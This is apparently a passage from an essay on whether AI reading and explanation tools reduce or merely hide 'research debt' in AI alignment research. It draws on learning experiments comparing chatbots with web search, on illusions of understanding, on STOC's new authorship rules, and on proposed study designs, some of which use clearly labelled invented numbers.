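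These shifts have plausible causes unrelated to how people search for papers, including companies' priorities and social divisions among researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, with much less on risks after a system is released. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. That figure covers 2020 to 2025 as a whole, so it can't show whether the division has grown.

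### What data would answer the question for alignment?

Researchers would first need papers and forum posts from before and after late 2022, selected by the same rule every year. Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 dataset could serve as a baseline. Corm's database covers later papers, and a reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has proposed clustering them by embeddings. But the database's thin coverage of 2020 and 2021 could make research seem to grow more varied afterwards. The papers and posts collected for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* would help with recent years.

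The researchers would then have to compare samples of equal size, as Hao and colleagues did, because a field that publishes 1,000 papers will usually cover more topics than one that publishes 50. To measure each researcher's breadth as well as the field's, they would also need to link each person's papers to their forum posts, some of which are pseudonymous.

Records of who used which tools, and for what, are the hardest data to obtain. AI detectors and LessWrong's labels identify text that a model wrote, but they don't show when a researcher used a chatbot only to find sources. The forums could partly fill this gap with a version of the Bing comparison, by checking whether visitors from chatbots open a narrower set of posts than visitors from ordinary search engines.

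An even better test would be an experiment in which a training programme for new alignment researchers gives a random half of its participants a literature assistant and records what everyone reads for three months. The organisers could count how many topics each person read about, and how many works any two people in the same group had in common. If the participants with the assistant each read about more topics than the others but had more works in common, the tool would be broadening each person's reading while making the group's reading more uniform.

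## Do these tools reduce research debt or hide it?

Tools that explain papers might reduce research debt, the effort a field leaves to its readers, or only hide it from their users. Explaining a difficult paper to one reader saves that person time but leaves the paper as difficult as before, so the next reader has to ask the tool again or struggle through alone. In experiments so far, people have mostly learned less from a chatbot than from searching the web, although students on taught courses have often benefited from chatbots. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with alignment research.

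### What can a model repair?

Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* lists four forms of debt: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and noise. The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page reprints the list.

Poor exposition is the easiest kind of research debt for a language model to repair, because the idea is sound and only a good explanation is missing. A forum post might use a term defined two posts earlier, skip a step that specialists do in their heads, and give no example. A model given all the posts can fill these gaps. The reader still has to check for dropped assumptions, as with any summary.

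Undigested ideas are harder for these tools to handle. Olah and Carter point out that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. Suppose a post argues that an AI system will keep its goal in new situations. In one paragraph "goal" means what the developers rewarded, and in another it means what the system pursues, but the author hasn't noticed the switch. A model asked for a simple explanation may pick one meaning and write a clear argument that the author never made. Readers of that explanation may think the argument works, whereas the original would have rightly confused them.

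A capable model could probably find the ambiguity if someone asked it to look for terms with two meanings. People who distil alignment research often do this sort of work without being asked. The Alignment Forum page lists "Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" and "Shard Theory in Nine Theses: a Distillation and Critical Appraisal", whose titles suggest that they evaluate ideas as well as explain them. *The benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the EA Forum, defines distillation as reorganising existing ideas into a new perspective, which also takes more than simpler wording. No tool can retrieve a researcher's unpublished version of an idea, which is sometimes much better than the published one.

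An explanation written for one reader can only partly fix bad notation, because notation is a shared convention. Olah and Carter complain that fields get stuck with the first notation anyone develops, such as the convention in physics that an object with extra electrons is negative. A model can translate a paper's symbols into ones a reader already knows, but two readers with different translations will have to go back to the original symbols to discuss the paper. A model could also suggest better notation for everyone, though researchers would still have to agree to use it.

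Olah and Carter think experts mainly experience research debt as noise, meaning more papers than they can filter. A reader often wants one simple sentence about a paper but has to struggle through the paper to get it. Models can now write that sentence with almost no effort, as in Corm's database of nearly 4,000 papers. But models also make papers easier to write, which adds to the noise.

One sentence may be too short, however. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (2026) proposes a formula for the value of a summary:

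value = R × U / C

R is how much of the source a reader could reconstruct from the summary, C is the attention it costs to read, and U is how far the reader can act on it. U stays close to 1 as a summary gets shorter, then collapses once the text no longer includes the conditions that make its claims valid. Here are some invented numbers for one paper:

| Version | R | U | C (minutes) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
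| Full paper | 0.95 | 1 | 60 | 0.016 |
| One page, with the conditions | 0.60 | 1 | 6 | 0.100 |
| One sentence, without them | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.020 |

The page is worth about six times as much per minute as the paper, while the sentence is worth hardly more than the paper. The formula is a way to think about the problem rather than a measurement, and the threshold will vary. The sentence is enough for an expert who already knows the usual conditions, but not for a newcomer.

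### The case that they reduce it

Too few people distil alignment research to keep up with it. Olah and Carter say that someone writing a textbook would have too much to cover to polish every idea, and that people who want to distil research have no career path. A language model is available at any hour. It can explain the algebra to a philosophy student and the jargon to a statistician, and both can ask it to try again. Liao and colleagues found that scientists do use ChatGPT this way, following up on its output after about a third of their requests, on average.

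The argument is strongest for work with few readers. Olah and Carter calculate that Olah's average blog post has over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves nearly 30 hours. Most alignment posts have far fewer readers. If a good explanation would save six interested readers half an hour each, it would save three hours, which doesn't justify spending ten hours writing it. Generating an explanation with a language model takes so little effort that it can be worthwhile even for one reader.

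By the essay's arithmetic, the tools can also save time across a whole field, provided their output is quick to check. In the example of a group of 101, more careful writing cut each person's total from 110 hours to 70. A tool that halved the 100 hours of reading without any extra writing would cut it to 60. But if readers spent 10 minutes checking the tool's output for each work, that would add almost 17 hours and bring the total to about 77, more than the 70 hours with careful writing. The tool saves more time than careful writing only if checking takes less than six minutes per work.

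Few alignment researchers seem to have discussed AI tools in terms of research debt, but several have acted as if the tools reduce it. Thibodeau planned a sidebar that would explain jargon and prerequisites, and LessWrong's developers built glossaries that define terms as people read.

### The case that they hide it

A chatbot's private explanation helps only the person who asked for it. If 50 newcomers each ask a chatbot about the same post, and each explanation has a 10% chance of being wrong, about five of them will be misled, and neither they nor the post's author will find out. A single published explanation with the same chance of error would also mislead five of the 50 on average, but somebody may point out the mistake in a comment, which helps every later reader.

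Authors also miss the questions that readers ask a chatbot instead of posting in the comments. When several readers ask in the comments what "goal" means, the author learns that the post is unclear and may realise that the idea is unclear too. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* reports that people are already substituting models for public question-and-answer sites. Full copies of LessWrong include comments, so someone could check whether the same has happened in alignment by counting the clarifying questions under posts from before and after late 2022.

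These tools may also give authors less reason to write clearly. In a group of 31, if each person spends 20 hours writing instead of 10, each saves 15 hours of reading, so the extra effort is worthwhile. If a tool has already halved the reading time, the same effort saves only 7.5 hours and is no longer worthwhile. Writing less carefully is then sensible if the tool's explanations are as good as the ones the authors would have written. If they aren't, the field loses the better explanations without noticing, and people who read without the tool are worse off. This is a prediction, and there seems to be no evidence yet on whether authors have changed how they write.

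Critics in the alignment community have mostly made narrower objections. A LessWrong user complained that nobody vouches for a definition that an AI wrote. Demski opposed making full automation the goal, because researchers still need some idea of what alignment research should be. Olah and Carter made the broadest objection, that a field can't hand distillation to less skilled outsiders. They were writing in 2017 about people, and their objection weakens as models get better at research. The objections about correction and reuse still apply, because other researchers can't correct or reuse a private explanation, however good it is.

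### Illusions of understanding

Hidden debt would matter less if people could tell when they had failed to understand something. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools make this harder. Their article in Nature describes four roles that scientists imagine for AI. One of these, the "Oracle", searches, evaluates and summarizes the literature, and so covers most of the tools that alignment researchers use for reading. Messeri and Crockett warn of three illusions:

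- **Explanatory depth.** People believe they understand something more deeply than they do. A student might be able to repeat that honest debaters should win, but not say what happens if the judge misses a faulty step.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. In alignment, this might mean forgetting questions that no benchmark can answer.
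- **Objectivity.** Scientists believe that a tool has no standpoint, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers. Someone who doesn't know that Anthropic developed constitutional AI might take Claude's recommendation of it as neutral.

The first illusion has the most evidence. People rely on what others in their community know, and they easily mistake that knowledge for their own. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported, without any basis, understanding it better themselves. In other experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with AI assistance.

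Messeri and Crockett argue that better models won't remove these illusions of understanding, because the illusions come from trust and not from the models' mistakes. A more accurate tool may even strengthen them by earning more trust. This seems right, but any good explanation, including a human-written blog post, can leave readers with the same false confidence. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, with or without AI. The useful comparison is therefore between people who read with a tool and people who read without one.

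Expertise probably matters as well. Messeri and Crockett suggest that the risks may be low when people use AI for work they could do themselves given enough time. This applies to an alignment researcher who skims summaries of papers in her own area, but not to a newcomer who asks for an explanation of an unfamiliar argument.

### Do people learn less from model-written summaries?

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, seven with a total of 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first few. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some learned about it from ChatGPT and others from a Google search, and then they all wrote the advice.

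The two groups in that comparison may simply have found different facts, so in the second experiment Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, everyone used Google to learn about a healthier lifestyle, but some saw ordinary links and others saw Google's AI-written overview.

People who learned from summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to person. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from found it less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search. Even when the summaries included live web links, people felt they had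 learned less. That matters for assistants like Stampy, whose main safeguard is a link beside each claim.

The experiments are less informative about how much people knew afterwards. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, other people's evaluations and software that analysed the texts, but a person can write a short text and still know a lot. The participants were also paid the same however good their advice was, so those with a ready-made summary had little reason to keep reading, whereas an alignment researcher whose next project depends on a paper has much more.

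In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) dealt with some of these problems by testing people's knowledge before and after eight days of learning. They randomly assigned participants to ChatGPT or Google and gave them a new subtopic in nutrition and meal planning each day. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI overview. Everyone had to use their tool for at least ten minutes a day, which makes it less likely that one group did worse only because its members stopped early.

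The test had nine multiple-choice and four open questions. Some tested factual recall, some required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned (for example, by judging two meal plans), and one required them to create a three-day plan. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse, especially on the questions that required critical judgement. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's tendency to produce finished solutions instead of explaining principles, and to its personalised, conversational style, which seems to have led people to ask narrower questions and explore less.

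If this finding carries over to alignment, a newcomer who asks whether debate works will get an answer but may never learn how to assess the next paper on debate. It may not carry over, because meal planning is an everyday skill and the participants came from a website that pays people to take part in studies.

*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, compared the two kinds of tool with 20 participants. The language model led to richer interactions but no clear overall difference in learning. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on tests than a control group. That is the pattern to expect if these tools create an illusion of understanding.

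### When AI help improves learning

Results from taught courses are more encouraging. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 studies, with 955 students in total, in which a language model served as a personalised learning aid. Students with the aid scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the aid did better than about 70% of those without it.

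The studies varied widely, though. The reviewers' prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so another such aid could do serious harm or a great deal of good. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that also found generally positive effects on achievement. In one, students' gains in autonomy were smaller and more fragile than their gains in knowledge.

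These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiments on web search. A student on a course usually has a syllabus, a teacher and an exam. Mittal and colleagues point out that people who learn informally lack that oversight, which makes them more likely to leave the hard thinking to the tool. Someone exploring alignment alone with a chatbot is in the same position as the people learning about meal planning, while someone in a training programme with a reading list and a mentor is closer to the medical student.

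The experiments also raise a problem for Olah and Carter, who compare learning a field to climbing a mountain and insist that the climb is debt, not progress. On their account, an ideal explanation lets readers follow a subject without realising that it was ever difficult. But Melumad and Yun think that people learn deeply partly because they have to find and combine sources, which would make some of the climb useful.

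The two views are compatible if some kinds of effort teach readers more than others. Readers learn very little from working out that two authors use different symbols for the same thing, but a good deal from comparing their arguments. A tool that only matched up the symbols would reduce research debt without making readers' knowledge shallower. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a similar compromise, in which students use AI to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then use a search engine to check sources and revise their answers. The philosophy student could ask a chatbot what researchers call her question, learn the term "scalable oversight", and then read the posts herself.

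### Two signs from research practice

The experiments tested ordinary people and students. Evidence about working scientists is more indirect, but it suggests that AI helps them produce ideas faster than they can test them. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

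An untested hypothesis is not research debt in Olah and Carter's sense, because its author may have explained it clearly. A backlog can be a good sign if the ideas in it are worth testing. Codreanu suspects that many are, but told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study did not measure their quality. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the backlog may be obvious next steps.

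Alignment researchers who experiment on language models can test many of their ideas on a computer, so their backlog of untested ideas should be smaller than a biologist's. But often the only way to test a conceptual idea is to think it through, and research debt builds up when people don't do this work. If models help people write conceptual posts faster than others can examine them, undigested ideas will pile up.

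Some researchers now worry about papers that even their authors don't fully understand. This concern has come up in theoretical computer science, which overlaps with alignment. Aaronson's *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, for example, mentions people trying to develop complexity theory for interpretability and alignment. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers fear talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

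For the 2027 conference, they are therefore trying new rules. Authors may use language models but must disclose substantive use. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

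The rules reflect what the organisers fear, but they don't measure how many authors fail to understand their papers. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers thought reasonable to expect. The increase could come from people who understand their work and finish it sooner.

The video is a good test of whether an author has digested an idea, because it is hard to explain a proof for 20 minutes without understanding it (though an author could memorise a script). More than a thousand authors will have to explain their work clearly, but STOC won't publish the videos, so only reviewers will see them. Publishing the good ones, with the authors' consent, would create a collection of distillations.

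### Publishing and correcting generated explanations

A middle position is to let models draft explanations, have experts correct them, and keep the results where others can find and criticise them. AISafety.info's human-written answers already follow this process, except for the model drafts. LessWrong's glossaries come closer, since Claude drafts the definitions and authors approve them.

Aaronson, writing about mathematics and computer science, describes what such tools might do for skilled explainers. He compares his own teaching methods to an ox-drawn plough, and the new human and AI tools, which can animate any mathematical concept, to tractors. He credits master explainers who use the tools, not the tools alone.

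Even with AI's help, experts can have to do a lot of work to explain a result. In 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with several other specialists, including Subhash Khot and Johan Håstad, and with the help of GPT-6 Astra. She then gave two whiteboard talks on it, and planned to repeat them and post a recording online. AI produced a result that hardly anyone understood, and then helped experts understand it well enough to teach it. But these experts were some of the best in the field, and they won't do the same for an ordinary paper.

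Whether correction is worthwhile depends on the number of readers. If each person who uses a private explanation spends 30 minutes reading and checking it, 50 readers spend 25 hours. If an expert instead spends three hours correcting one draft, which readers can then trust and read in 10 minutes, the total is

3 + (50 × 10 / 60) ≈ 11 hours

The shared version saves each reader 20 minutes, so with more than nine readers it saves more time than the three hours the expert spends on it. The real threshold is higher because an expert's time is scarcer than a newcomer's. A private explanation will still be the sensible choice for most posts, but a shared, corrected one is worthwhile for the few dozen arguments that every newcomer asks about.

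Correcting a fluent draft also takes less effort than writing from scratch, which is both an advantage and a weakness. An expert who checks each sentence may find no errors and still miss that the draft leaves out an ambiguity in the original. The expert could first list what is unclear or disputed in the work, then check whether the draft includes those points. A published explanation should also include the version of the work it covers and the name of whoever corrected it, and readers should be able to comment on it. Otherwise it will go out of date, as the public Stampy dataset has.

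### How to tell the difference

A measure of hidden debt has to include people who aren't using the tool. One approach is to recruit comparable newcomers every year and record how long they take to reach a fixed standard, such as being able to explain the main arguments for and against debate. Half could use an AI assistant and half could use only what people have written and published. These invented results show how to interpret the figures:

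| Situation | Hours with the tool | Hours without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | – | 100 |
| Debt has fallen | 50 | 60 |
| Debt is hidden | 50 | 100 |
| Debt is hidden and growing | 50 | 130 |

The middle column is the same in the last three rows, so measuring only the people who use the tool would reveal nothing about the debt. The standard has to stay fixed, or the field might seem harder to learn only because it has grown.

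That experiment measures the field's writing. To measure the tools' effect on individual readers, organisers of a training programme could randomly assign participants to learn with or without an assistant, then test everyone without it a month later. The questions should include a new post whose hidden assumption participants have to find, because someone can memorise a summary without learning to do this. Participants should also predict their scores. If those who used the assistant overestimate their scores by 20 points and the others by 5, the assistant has probably contributed to an illusion of understanding.

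Researchers' performance without these tools may matter little if they will always have them, but they still have to notice when a model's account of an alignment argument is wrong, as it sometimes is. Few people worry that accountants would be slower without a calculator, because a calculator almost never gives a wrong answer. A fairer test would therefore let everyone use the assistant at the end, but give them some explanations with deliberate errors, such as a missing assumption. If the people who learned with the assistant catch fewer of these errors, they lack understanding that they still need.
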